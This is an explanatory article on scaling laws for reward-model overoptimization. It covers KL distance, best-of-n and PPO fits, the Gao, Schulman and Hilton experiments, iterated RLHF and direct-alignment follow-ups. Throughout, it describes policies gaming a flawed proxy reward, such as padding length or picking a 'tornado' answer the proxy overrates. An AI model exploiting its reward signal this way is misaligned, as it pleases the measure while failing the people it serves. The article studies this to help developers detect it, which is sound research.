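# Reward-model overoptimization scaling laws as a coarse-grained law about AI safety

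## Reward models, distance from the initial policy, and the question at issue

Reward-model overoptimization is a failure that appears when developers train a language model to earn high scores from a second model that stands in for human judgement. The responses improve at first, but past some point they get worse while the scores keep climbing. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in quality under controlled conditions at OpenAI. They found that short formulas, each with two fitted coefficients, describe well how average quality changes with the language model's distance from its starting point.

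Researchers call a language model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt. The initial policy is the model before optimization begins, usually after some fine-tuning on examples that people wrote.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these choices into a training signal. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did this for summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They sampled pairs of summaries from several sources, paid labelers to pick the better of each pair, and published a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. They then added a final layer to a language model that could already write summaries, so that it outputs a single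 number, the reward r.

Training adjusts the weights until differences in reward predict the labelers' choices through the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal rewards give each summary a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the summary the labeler chose, averaged over the dataset, so confident mistakes increase it the most. The probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so adding a constant to every score does not change them, and researchers can choose where to put zero. Gao and colleagues put it at the average score of the initial policy.

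The reward model is only a proxy for what the labelers want. Stiennon and colleagues attribute this to its limited capacity and to its training on a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries. Doubling the data raised the model's accuracy on held-out comparisons by only about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. Their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model was nearly as accurate as a single human, but it overrated length. When labelers had improved a summary by making it shorter, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. This bias does limited harm when the reward model only ranks ordinary summaries, but it matters much more when a policy is trained to earn high scores, because length is easy to add.

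The labels are also imperfect. In the same project, labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%, so the reward model learns some noise. People also reward appearances. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because the model approximates data that captures human preferences incompletely.

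### Two ways to optimize against the score

Best-of-n sampling, the simpler method, draws n responses from the initial policy, scores each with the proxy reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. It changes no weights, but it still defines a new policy, which is the distribution of the responses it selects. Raising n makes the selection stricter, but the compute needed for each answer grows in proportion to n. Even so, the method can compete with much more complex ones. *Measuring Goodhart's law*, an OpenAI post by two of the three people behind the later scaling-law experiments, reports that in WebGPT, a question-answering system that browses the web, picking the best of 64 answers outperformed the version trained with reinforcement learning.

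Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), and in outline it repeats a short cycle:

1. The policy writes a response, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.
2. The proxy reward model scores the complete response.
3. A further network, the value function, supplies the score that one would have expected.
4. The algorithm raises the probability of tokens in responses that beat the expectation and lowers it for the rest.

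PPO restrains each update so that the policy stays close to its own recent version. That keeps training stable, but it puts no ceiling on the total distance travelled, because every update starts from where the last one ended. Developers therefore often add a penalty for leaving the initial policy. Stiennon and colleagues trained on

r(x, y) − λ log( π(y|x) / π_init(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the current policy and λ the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is large when the current policy has made a response much more likely than it used to be. They wanted the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a few favourite outputs, and to keep it near the kind of text on which the reward model had trained.

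### KL divergence and the distance d

To chart quality against the amount of optimization, one needs a measure that applies to both methods. PPO has training steps and best-of-n has none. The common choice is the quantity inside that penalty, averaged over the current policy's own responses. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_init) = average, over responses y drawn from π, of log( π(y) / π_init(y) )

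When there are many prompts, the divergence is also averaged over them. QuantEcon's *Statistical Divergence Measures* traces the idea to Kullback and Leibler, who in 1951 took the logarithm of a likelihood ratio as the information that one draw gives for telling two distributions apart. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

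A toy policy makes this concrete. Suppose it can answer only "yes" or "no", each with probability 1/2, and the proxy prefers "yes". Best-of-2 returns "no" only when both draws are "no", which happens a quarter of the time, so the new policy answers "yes" with probability 3/4. Then

KL = 3/4 × log(0.75/0.5) + 1/4 × log(0.25/0.5) ≈ 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats.

As n increases, the policy approaches always answering "yes", and the divergence rises towards a limit of log 2, about 0.69 nats. The divergence is asymmetric, so it is not strictly a distance. Swapping the two policies in the best-of-2 case changes it from 0.131 to 0.144 nats.

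The KL divergence also grows with the square of a small change, so Gao and colleagues use its square root, d = √KL. In the toy case, moving the probability of "yes" from 1/2 to 5/8 gives a KL divergence of 0.032 nats. Moving it twice as far, to 3/4, gives 0.131 nats, about four times as much. The corresponding values of d are 0.18 and 0.36, so d roughly doubles when the shift doubles, as a distance should.

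OpenAI points out that if one keeps sampling from the initial policy until a response lands in some chosen set, the resulting policy's divergence from the initial policy is minus the logarithm of that set's probability. A divergence of ten nats therefore corresponds to restricting the initial policy to a set of responses that it would hit about once in 22,000 tries.

For best-of-n one can work out the divergence with pencil and paper. Rank all possible responses by proxy score, and give each a percentile u between 0 and 1 according to where it falls among the initial policy's responses. A single draw has a uniformly distributed percentile. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. That density is also the ratio of new to old probability. Its logarithm is log n + (n−1) log u, and the average of log u under the new density is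 −1/n. Hence

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

The formula does not depend on the reward model, so a good proxy and a terrible one move the policy equally far for the same n, provided that neither gives tied scores. Experimenters who use best-of-n can therefore calculate the distance on the graph's horizontal axis, while those who use PPO have to estimate it from samples.

| n | KL by the formula (nats) | d | Exact KL for the yes/no policy (nats) |
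|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.69 |
| 512 | 5.24 | 2.29 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.69 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.69 |

In best-of-n sampling, KL divergence grows only logarithmically with the number of samples, so going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 takes sixty times the work but raises d only from about 2.4 to about 3.2. PPO reaches such distances easily. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against one reward model with penalty strengths of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, and the policies ended up 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats from the initial policy. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning, in settings such as summarization, typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

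The last column of the table shows that the formula can be badly wrong. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which much of the literature had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The derivation above assumes that percentiles vary continuously, which fails when the same response is likely to turn up more than once among the n draws. For the two-outcome policy, which they use as their example, the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000, but the true value is 0.69. They also show that the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the single most likely response. This bound guarantees an error below 0.02 nats if δ is at most one in a hundred million for n = 1,000, or about three in a trillion for n = 60,000. For long free-form answers, δ is probably small enough for the formula to be usable.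 For prompts with an obvious one-word answer, the formula overstates how far the policy has moved, perhaps by a lot.

### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing in the 1970s about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. Keith Hoskin gave this idea its familiar wording in 1996: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues trace many of the ideas behind it to Goodhart and to a 1969 paper by Donald Campbell. Reward models fit the pattern closely because their scores track quality among responses like those in the training comparisons, but optimization moves the policy towards responses unlike them.

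Observing overoptimization requires two scores for the same responses: the proxy reward, which the optimizer sees, and the gold reward, which the experimenter treats as the truth. Human raters could supply the gold reward at great expense, but Gao and colleagues use a larger reward model, which also labels the proxy's training data. Overoptimization begins when the gold reward peaks, after which further optimization raises the proxy reward but lowers the gold reward. A gap between the two scores is not enough to show overoptimization. If the proxy reward rises by 2 and the gold reward by 1, the responses have still improved, though by less than the proxy indicated.

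Overoptimization is easy to confuse with overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh ones from the same task. Lambert draws the line at what goes wrong. An overoptimized policy really has become better at earning reward, on new prompts as well as old ones, and the fault lies in what the reward measures. Testing the policy on more held-out prompts with the same reward model would therefore not expose the problem. (One can still file overfitting under Goodhart's law, as Gao and colleagues do, by regarding the score on a finite sample as the proxy.)

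### Coarse-grained quantities

A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, too many to track individually. Pressure is the average force that their collisions exert on each unit area of wall. It leaves out nearly everything else about the molecules, yet a simple law relates it to volume and temperature. A quantity like this, which averages over many microscopic details and discards the rest, is called coarse-grained, or macroscopic.

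The best-known example in machine learning is test loss, a language model's average prediction error on text it did not see in training. Test loss depends on billions of weights, but within a family of models it falls along a smooth power law as developers add computation, data or parameters. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) take such regularities as evidence that a physics-like theory of neural-network training, which they call learning mechanics, is coming. Nobody has yet derived the power laws' exponents from the properties of realistic data and architectures. For now the laws are phenomenological, meaning that they fit the measurements without an underlying theory, as Kepler's and Boyle's laws did at first. Simon and colleagues caution that most aggregate statistics follow no simple law, or seem not to until someone plots them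 against the right quantity.

Both axes of an overoptimization graph are coarse-grained in this sense. The mean gold reward and the divergence used to compute d are both averages over prompts and sampled responses. Neither shows which prompts led to bad responses, what those responses looked like, or what happened inside the network.

Some people who think about AI safety hold that laws about such aggregates cannot inform alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want from them. On that view, even a complete theory of average loss might not show whether a system is safe. Simon and colleagues expect their own programme to inform alignment, and they list rigorous foundations for safety work among its goals. The overoptimization curves seem to offer a test of this disagreement, because they state a law about an average that developers can use to tell when further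 training against a stand-in for human judgement starts to make a system worse by that judgement. Whether the curves settle the matter depends on how widely the law holds and how much of what people mean by alignment is captured by average gold reward.

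## The controlled experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Gao and colleagues used a reward model to supply the gold scores, so they could score every response by computation alone and measure the many small differences needed to fit a curve. But the experiments show only how far a learned proxy departs from the gold model that labelled its training data, not how far the gold model departs from what people want.

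### A gold model in place of human raters

The gold model has 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 models to follow written instructions. The prompts are of the kind that project used and cover a broad range of tasks. The procedure had four steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models on demonstrations that people had written. This gave them initial policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and most experiments used the smaller one.
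2. The policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt, the gold model scored both, and the higher score decided which response counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers held back 10% for testing.
3. They trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the remaining 90,000 comparisons.
4. They optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by PPO, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

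These labels are cleaner than human ones. The response with the higher gold score won every comparison, however small the margin, whereas people often disagree about which response is better. Gao and colleagues also tried sampling the labels at random, but the results were noisier. Because the clean labels treat narrow and wide wins identically, the proxies' scores do not reflect the gold model's confidence. The researchers corrected for this after the experiments by rescaling each proxy's scores. They also scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so gold rewards are measured in standard deviations from the initial policy's average.

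Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained two more proxies, with fewer than 3 million parameters, but excluded them because their accuracy was near chance and their results fell off the trend. This was sensible, since a reward model that guesses gives the optimizer almost no useful signal. But it means the smooth trends described below hold only for reward models that have learned something from their data.

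Measuring best-of-n naively would waste all but one of every n responses. The researchers used a cheaper estimator from the WebGPT project, which OpenAI had described a few months earlier. One draws N responses to a prompt, ranks them by proxy score, and considers every possible subset of n. The response ranked i-th from the bottom wins a subset when the other n − 1 members all rank below it, so its gold score gets the weight

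C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four responses and n = 2 there are six pairs, of which the responses win 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the weights are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The same N responses serve for every n up to N, which makes a whole curve affordable. The formula log n − (n−1)/n supplies the horizontal coordinate.

In the PPO runs, the researchers set the penalty for moving away from the initial policy to zero, except in one experiment that tested the penalty. They left most other settings at their defaults and warn that different settings might produce different trends.

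### The two formulas and the alternatives

Gao and colleagues found that the average gold reward at distance d follows

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Both formulas give the gain over the initial policy, so R(0) = 0. Dividing each by d gives the gold reward per unit of distance, which falls linearly with d for best-of-n and with log d for reinforcement learning. In both cases, β is the steepness of that fall. For best-of-n, α is the slope of the gold reward curve at d = 0, whereas for reinforcement learning it is the gold reward at d = 1, where log d = 0. The α values for the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

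The researchers found these formulas by trying different forms on all the curves they had collected with different proxy sizes and amounts of data, not by deriving them from theory. So the formulas are phenomenological laws, and the rejected forms are worth examining.

The logarithmic formula has an obvious defect. Its slope is α − β − β log d, which grows without limit as d approaches zero. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the slope is 0.6 at d = 1, about 1.5 at d = 0.1 and about 3.4 at d = 0.001. An infinitesimal change to the policy would then bring an infinite return per unit of distance, which makes no sense, and the researchers say that the formula probably fails near the origin. They tried two ways of repairing it:

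- **d(α − β log(1 + d))** has slope α at the origin, but its predictions for distances beyond the fitted data were substantially worse. Replacing the 1 with a fitted number would add a third coefficient.
- **d(α − βd^γ)**, a power law, also has slope α at the origin. It too needs a third coefficient, the exponent γ, and the best fits made γ small.

The power law shows how the two published formulas are related. With the constants regrouped, it reads

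R(d) = d(α − β (d^γ − 1)/γ).

As γ approaches zero, (d^γ − 1)/γ approaches log d, and the expression becomes the reinforcement-learning formula. At γ = 1 it becomes the best-of-n formula, apart from a shift in α. Both formulas therefore belong to one family, in which a smaller γ means that the returns to distance fade more gradually. The best fits for reinforcement learning already had small values of γ, so the researchers could drop it. They accepted a formula that is wrong at very short distances because it predicts better at long ones, where overoptimization happens.

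### Where the curves peak and where the gain runs out

Setting the slope to zero gives both peaks. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. For reinforcement learning, α − β − β log d = 0 gives d = exp(α/β − 1). The bracketed term in the formula equals β at that distance, so the height is β times the distance. The gain over the initial policy falls to zero when the bracketed term does, at d = α/β for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β) for reinforcement learning.

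The last two columns of the table show a worked example of each, with coefficients chosen for easy arithmetic, not taken from the experiments.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-n with α = 1, β = 0.2 | Reinforcement learning with α = 1, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) | 2.5 | 4.48 |
| KL at the peak (nats) | α²/4β² | exp(2α/β − 2) | 6.25 | 20.1 |
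| Gold reward at the peak | α²/4β | β exp(α/β − 1) | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| Distance d where the gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) | 5 | 12.2 |
| KL where the gain is gone (nats) | α²/β² | exp(2α/β) | 25 | 148 |

In the original paper, the caption of a graph of predicted maximum gold scores for best-of-n gives their formula as α/2β, which is the location of the peak, not its height. The version that Gao and colleagues published at ICML in 2023 has the same caption. In the example above, the caption's formula would give 2.5, but the true maximum is 1.25. The slip does not affect the fitted curves, but anyone who uses the caption's formula to predict the maximum gold score will be wrong by a factor of 2/α.

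If one measures distance as a multiple u of the distance at the peak, and gold reward as a fraction of the maximum, α and β drop out. Every best-of-n curve becomes u(2 − u), and every reinforcement-learning curve becomes u(1 − log u). The two coefficients only stretch the axes, so the cost of stopping too early or too late is the same for every proxy:

| KL as a multiple of KL at the peak | Share of the maximum gain, best-of-n | Share of the maximum gain, reinforcement learning |
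|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 75% | 85% |
| 1/2 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

Stopping optimization too early loses less than stopping too late. A developer who stops at half the KL divergence of the peak gives up less than a tenth of the available improvement with either method. Continuing to four times the peak value loses all of it with best-of-n. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the gain disappears later, at e² (about 7.4) times the peak value.

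In practice, best-of-n rarely reaches the point where the gain vanishes, because it would take too much compute. In the illustrative example, the gain peaks at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, and vanishes at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because further training steps keep increasing the distance.

### Predicting 60,000 samples from 1,000

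Gao and colleagues tested their best-of-n formula on new data, because a formula chosen to fit existing curves will fit them whether or not it predicts new ones. They had chosen the formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then ran a new experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The new measurements followed the curve that they had fitted to the smaller range.

Going from 1,000 to 60,000 samples adds only about 0.7 to d, but the illustrative coefficients suggest that this was enough to make the test meaningful. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n formula gives a gold reward of 1.15 at n = 64, 1.25 at n = 1,000 and 1.16 at n = 60,000. The logarithmic formula, fitted to the first two of these points, gives 1.28 at the third. An experiment that can measure a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation can therefore distinguish the decline predicted by the first formula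 from the small rise predicted by the second.

The test for reinforcement learning was weaker. Gao and colleagues explain in the conference version that they chose the logarithmic form after seeing all the data. They then fitted its two coefficients to the low-KL part of each curve and checked how well the fitted curve matched the rest. This tests whether the early measurements determine the coefficients well enough to predict the later ones. It does not test the choice of formula, because they would not have chosen a form that failed on the later data. In both cases the evidence is a graph of the fitted curves over the measurements, with no numerical error to compare with other work.

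The regularity also belongs to averages over many prompts. The researchers print the best-of-n answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter policy to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", as selected by a proxy with 12 million parameters:

| n | Answer, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mussels or clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | a pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
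| 30 | something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | a borehole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The method guarantees that the proxy score never falls. The gold score rises, drops, stays low for a while and ends at its highest value. Nobody could have recovered a parabola from this one prompt or predicted the tornado from α and β. In the last row, the gold model scores the pothole above the sponge, which shows its limits as a judge.

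### Larger proxies and more comparisons

The most useful finding for a developer is that the coefficients follow trends. Gao and colleagues held the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, and varied only the size of the proxy. In the best-of-n fits, both α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of proxy size. In the reinforcement-learning fits, they could use one value of α for all proxies, so only β varied, and it fell smoothly as the proxies grew. Lambert reads the main graph as showing that the curves for larger proxies peak later and fall more gently.

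With α fixed, a modest change in β moves the peak a long way because β is in the denominator of an exponent. For illustration, take α = 1 again. If β falls from 0.5 to 0.35, the peak moves from about 7 nats to about 41, and its height rises from 1.36 to 2.24. A developer who misjudged β by a quarter would therefore get the peak quality roughly right but badly misjudge how much training is safe.

A constant α also forces all the reinforcement-learning curves through the same point, with gold reward α at d = 1. At shorter distances the logarithm is negative, so a larger β raises the predicted gold reward and the worst proxies come out best, which is another reason to distrust the formula near the origin.

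The logarithmic trend cannot continue indefinitely either, because a β that falls by the same amount with every tenfold increase in proxy size eventually reaches zero, and the formula then has no peak. The experiments do not support extrapolating that far. The largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model, and Gao and colleagues caution that their method underestimates overoptimization, probably more so as the proxy approaches the gold model in size.

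More training data also gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, though the pattern was less regular. The main comparison varied the number of comparisons used to train a 12-million-parameter proxy; for best-of-n, the researchers also tested every combination of proxy size and data size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely improved on chance, and their policies gained little. Larger proxies did better above this threshold, but they did not need substantially less data to reach it. Gao and colleagues mention that this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be an artefact of their setup.

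Gao, Schulman and Hilton ruled out the explanation that reward models trained on small datasets did worse only because they were trained for too few steps. A reward model that performs at chance has a test loss of log 2, or about 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and four passes over the same data reduced it to 0.684. A single pass over 8,000 different comparisons, which takes as many steps as the four passes, reduced it to 0.655. The gold reward also did not change with repetition but rose substantially with fresh data.

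The researchers also suspected that a proxy's test loss alone might determine how well it holds up under optimization, so that a small proxy trained on a lot of data and a large one trained on little would do equally well if their losses were equal. If so, developers could summarize everything about the proxy that affects the outcome with one coarse-grained number, measured before any optimization begins. The researchers plotted test loss against the gold reward at n = 1,000 for all their combinations of proxy size and data, and describe the support as weak, so the idea remains a conjecture, though an attractive one.

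Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no clean trend in α and β as the number of comparisons varied. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows as the square root of whichever is smaller, the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the permitted KL divergence. They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and report that the law accounts for 97% to 99% of the variance. If they are right, going from 100,000 comparisons to 200,000 would raise the maximum gain by only about 3%, and the KL divergence beyond which the achievable gain stops growing would increase only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their law does not describe the decline in gold reward under further optimization, so it supplements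 the 2022 formulas without replacing them.

### The policy and its route

Gao and colleagues found little sign that a more capable policy exploits a flawed reward model faster. They compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, optimized against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, as expected of a model with less room to improve. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Results with a 3-billion-parameter proxy looked similar.

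This result is reassuring, but the evidence is thin. Two sizes cannot establish a trend, and both policies are small by the standards of 2026. The researchers suggest a possible explanation for the result. If we view this kind of training as Bayesian updating, with the initial policy as the prior, a larger policy may simply be a more accurate prior about what human demonstrations look like, without optimizing any harder against the reward model.

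In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the strength of the penalty for moving away from the initial policy, with the policy and the proxy both at 1.2 billion parameters. A stronger penalty made training settle at a shorter distance from the initial policy, but at any given distance the gold reward was the same as in a run without a penalty. A developer could therefore have achieved the same results by training without the penalty and stopping early.

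In these runs, distance behaved like a state variable in physics, because its value determined the gold reward regardless of how the policy reached that distance. At equal distance, though, the runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward, and so a larger gap between proxy and gold. The penalized and unpenalized policies must therefore have differed, even though the gold model scored them alike on average. When a reader of their online summary asked about this, Gao and colleagues replied that they had no great answer. They guessed that runs with a high penalty take many more steps to cover the same distance, and that the extra steps do something strange.

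The researchers are less confident in this result than in their others, and it is not a general argument against KL penalties. They report seeing it again in other environments, but not under some other training settings. PPO's built-in limit on each update, like a KL penalty, slows the policy's departure from its starting point, and the researchers do not know why this limit appears to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty does.

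### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning compared

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning differ most in how much KL divergence they use. Lambert estimates from the main graph that reinforcement learning needs about ten times as much, both to improve the gold reward and to degrade it. It uses more because PPO builds each update on the last one, whereas best-of-n only reweights responses that the initial policy already produces. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence in these runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the steps.

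When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of distance, the curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning still needed a larger rise in proxy reward at first to achieve the same gold reward, but it later reached a higher peak than best-of-n. The researchers conclude that distance works well for comparisons within one method but poorly for comparisons between methods, so a KL limit found safe for best-of-n does not carry over to reinforcement learning.

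Gao and colleagues say they used KL divergence mostly because earlier work did. When asked whether the entropy of the policy's outputs, a measure of how varied its responses are, would have worked as well, they said they had no entropy data at hand. They expected a similar but noisier graph and a worse fit, because entropy fluctuates more during training.

### The score that would not fit

Oddly, the researchers could model the gold reward, which the optimizer never sees, better than the proxy reward that it directly raises. The proxy reward for best-of-n looks almost linear in d, but it bends slightly, and a linear fit did not work well. They then tried the formulas they had used for the gold reward. The fitted β for best-of-n was much lower, as one would expect of a score that does not peak and then fall, but for both methods the formulas underestimated the proxy reward at higher KL divergence.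 After a bend at small d, the proxy reward seems to grow roughly linearly in d. Very small reward models and datasets produced some outliers.

This limits the use of the law in practice. A developer can observe the proxy reward for free throughout training, but no formula from these experiments shows how to infer from its curve how close the gold reward is to its peak. To find α and β, the developer needs gold scores for at least the early part of the run, or coefficients from earlier runs with similar reward models. If human raters are the gold standard, the developer would have to pay for enough ratings to estimate both coefficients.

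### Retraining the reward model in rounds

Developers often avoid optimizing for long against one fixed reward model. They optimize for a while, collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses, train a new reward model on them and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to work out what this should achieve, under two assumptions. The coefficients α and β stay the same in every round, and distances add up, so that k rounds of length d/k take the policy a total distance d. Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the sum over all k rounds is

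R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining over k rounds gains βd log k more than a single run over the same total distance. It therefore reduces the loss that β describes, but not any shortfall already in α. In the illustrative case with α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single run peaks at d = 4.48 with a gold reward of 1.79. Four rounds covering the same total distance would reach 4.28. The peak would also move to k times the distance and k times the height, because each round could go as far as the single run did.

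The formula implies that, at a fixed total distance, the gain grows without limit as k increases, so a developer could reach any quality by retraining often enough. This absurd result comes from the same infinite slope at the origin, because more rounds mean shorter ones, and the formula is steepest and least believable at short distances. The same calculation with the best-of-n formula would give d(α − βd/k), which never exceeds αd. Gao, Schulman and Hilton say that the result for repeated retraining can hold only up to some maximum k, and they leave it to others to find that limit and check the assumptions.

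The assumption that distances add is also stronger than it looks. Gao, Schulman and Hilton based it on d growing in proportion to training steps within a run. For small changes, distances add when successive rounds push the policy in the same direction. If each new reward model pushed it in a direction unrelated to the earlier ones, the squares of the distances would add instead, and four equal rounds would take the policy only twice as far as one.

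Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the procedure with a 410-million-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. The best scheme trained each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far and reset the policy to its starting point before every round. With this scheme, the gap between proxy and gold rewards narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. The improvements got smaller and began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

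These results fit the direction of the 2022 prediction better than its details. Retraining did help, most of all with the collapse at long distances, which β describes. But the proxies improved as their data accumulated, so there is little reason to think the coefficients stayed constant. The formula also adds up distances, whereas in the successful scheme the policy returns to its starting point, so its distances don't accumulate.

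Carrying the policy over from one round to the next is closer to what the formula assumes, but it worked worst. Wolf and colleagues found that such policies began each new round already far from the initial policy. After the policies overoptimized again in the second round, their mean gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, since a policy that produces only a few kinds of response gives a better reward model little to select from. This is not a clean test of the formula, because the rounds were long and the formula concerns short rounds that stop before much damage is done. But the formula gives every round the full benefit of α, however badly the previous round ended, and the experiment indicates that earlier rounds can damage a policy in ways that a better reward model does not repair.

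## Repeating the measurement with other models, optimizers and tasks

The 2022 formulas came from experiments at one company with GPT-3 models, one gold model and two optimizers. If they describe something general about optimizing against a flawed score, they should still hold when the model, labels, optimizer or task changes. Other groups have tried all of these changes, but they usually made several at once and seldom took enough measurements to distinguish between formulas.

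### Direct alignment, which trains no separate reward model

The most direct test of the reinforcement-learning formula used methods that have no separate reward model. They start from a mathematical fact about ordinary RLHF. When a penalty of strength λ multiplies the KL divergence, the policy with the best trade-off between reward and penalty is

π(y|x) = π_init(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

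r(x, y) = λ log( π(y|x) / π_init(y|x) ) + λ log Z(x)

Any policy is therefore the best one for some reward function, and its probabilities reveal which. Nobody can compute Z(x) for realistic text, but it has the same value for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference r(A) − r(B) in the Bradley-Terry formula. If A is the response that the labeler preferred, the difference is

m = λ log( π(A|x)/π_init(A|x) ) − λ log( π(B|x)/π_init(B|x) )

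Direct alignment algorithms train the policy on stored comparisons to raise this margin m. Three of them differ only in the loss they apply to it:

- **Direct preference optimization (DPO)** uses −log(1/(1 + e^−m)), the same loss that trains an ordinary reward model. It keeps falling as m grows.
- **Identity preference optimization (IPO)** uses (m − 1)², so a margin above 1 costs as much as one equally far below it.
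- **Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC)** uses max(0, 1 − m), which exerts no further pressure once m reaches 1.

The penalty strength λ determines how far the policy has to move. To reach a margin of 1, the odds of A against B must grow by a factor of e^(1/λ), which is about 7 for λ = 0.5 and about 22,000 for λ = 0.1.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They trained with each of the three losses at seven penalty strengths, for one pass over the data. They used GPT-4 Turbo as the gold standard to judge each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts against the summaries in the dataset.

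As KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell under all three losses. Runs with weak penalties typically did best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter models moved furthest from their starting point, gained little and began to decline almost at once. The largest models declined less, and with IPO they declined little or not at all.

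This effect of model size can be reconciled with the finding of Gao and colleagues that a larger policy overoptimizes at about the same distance as a smaller one. In direct alignment the policy is also its own reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger proxy, and larger proxies resisted overoptimization better in the 2022 experiments.

### A tie between two formulas

Rafailov and colleagues fitted d(α − β log d) to these results, using the win rate in place of the gold reward. The root-mean-square error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the logarithmic formula. That quadratic is the formula Gao and colleagues proposed for best-of-n, except that it may include a constant term.

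The comparison therefore supports using the square root of KL more than it supports either formula. Written in terms of d, a quadratic in KL contains only a constant, d² and d⁴, so it is flat at d = 0. The other two curves rise from the start, and fitting the data seems to require this.

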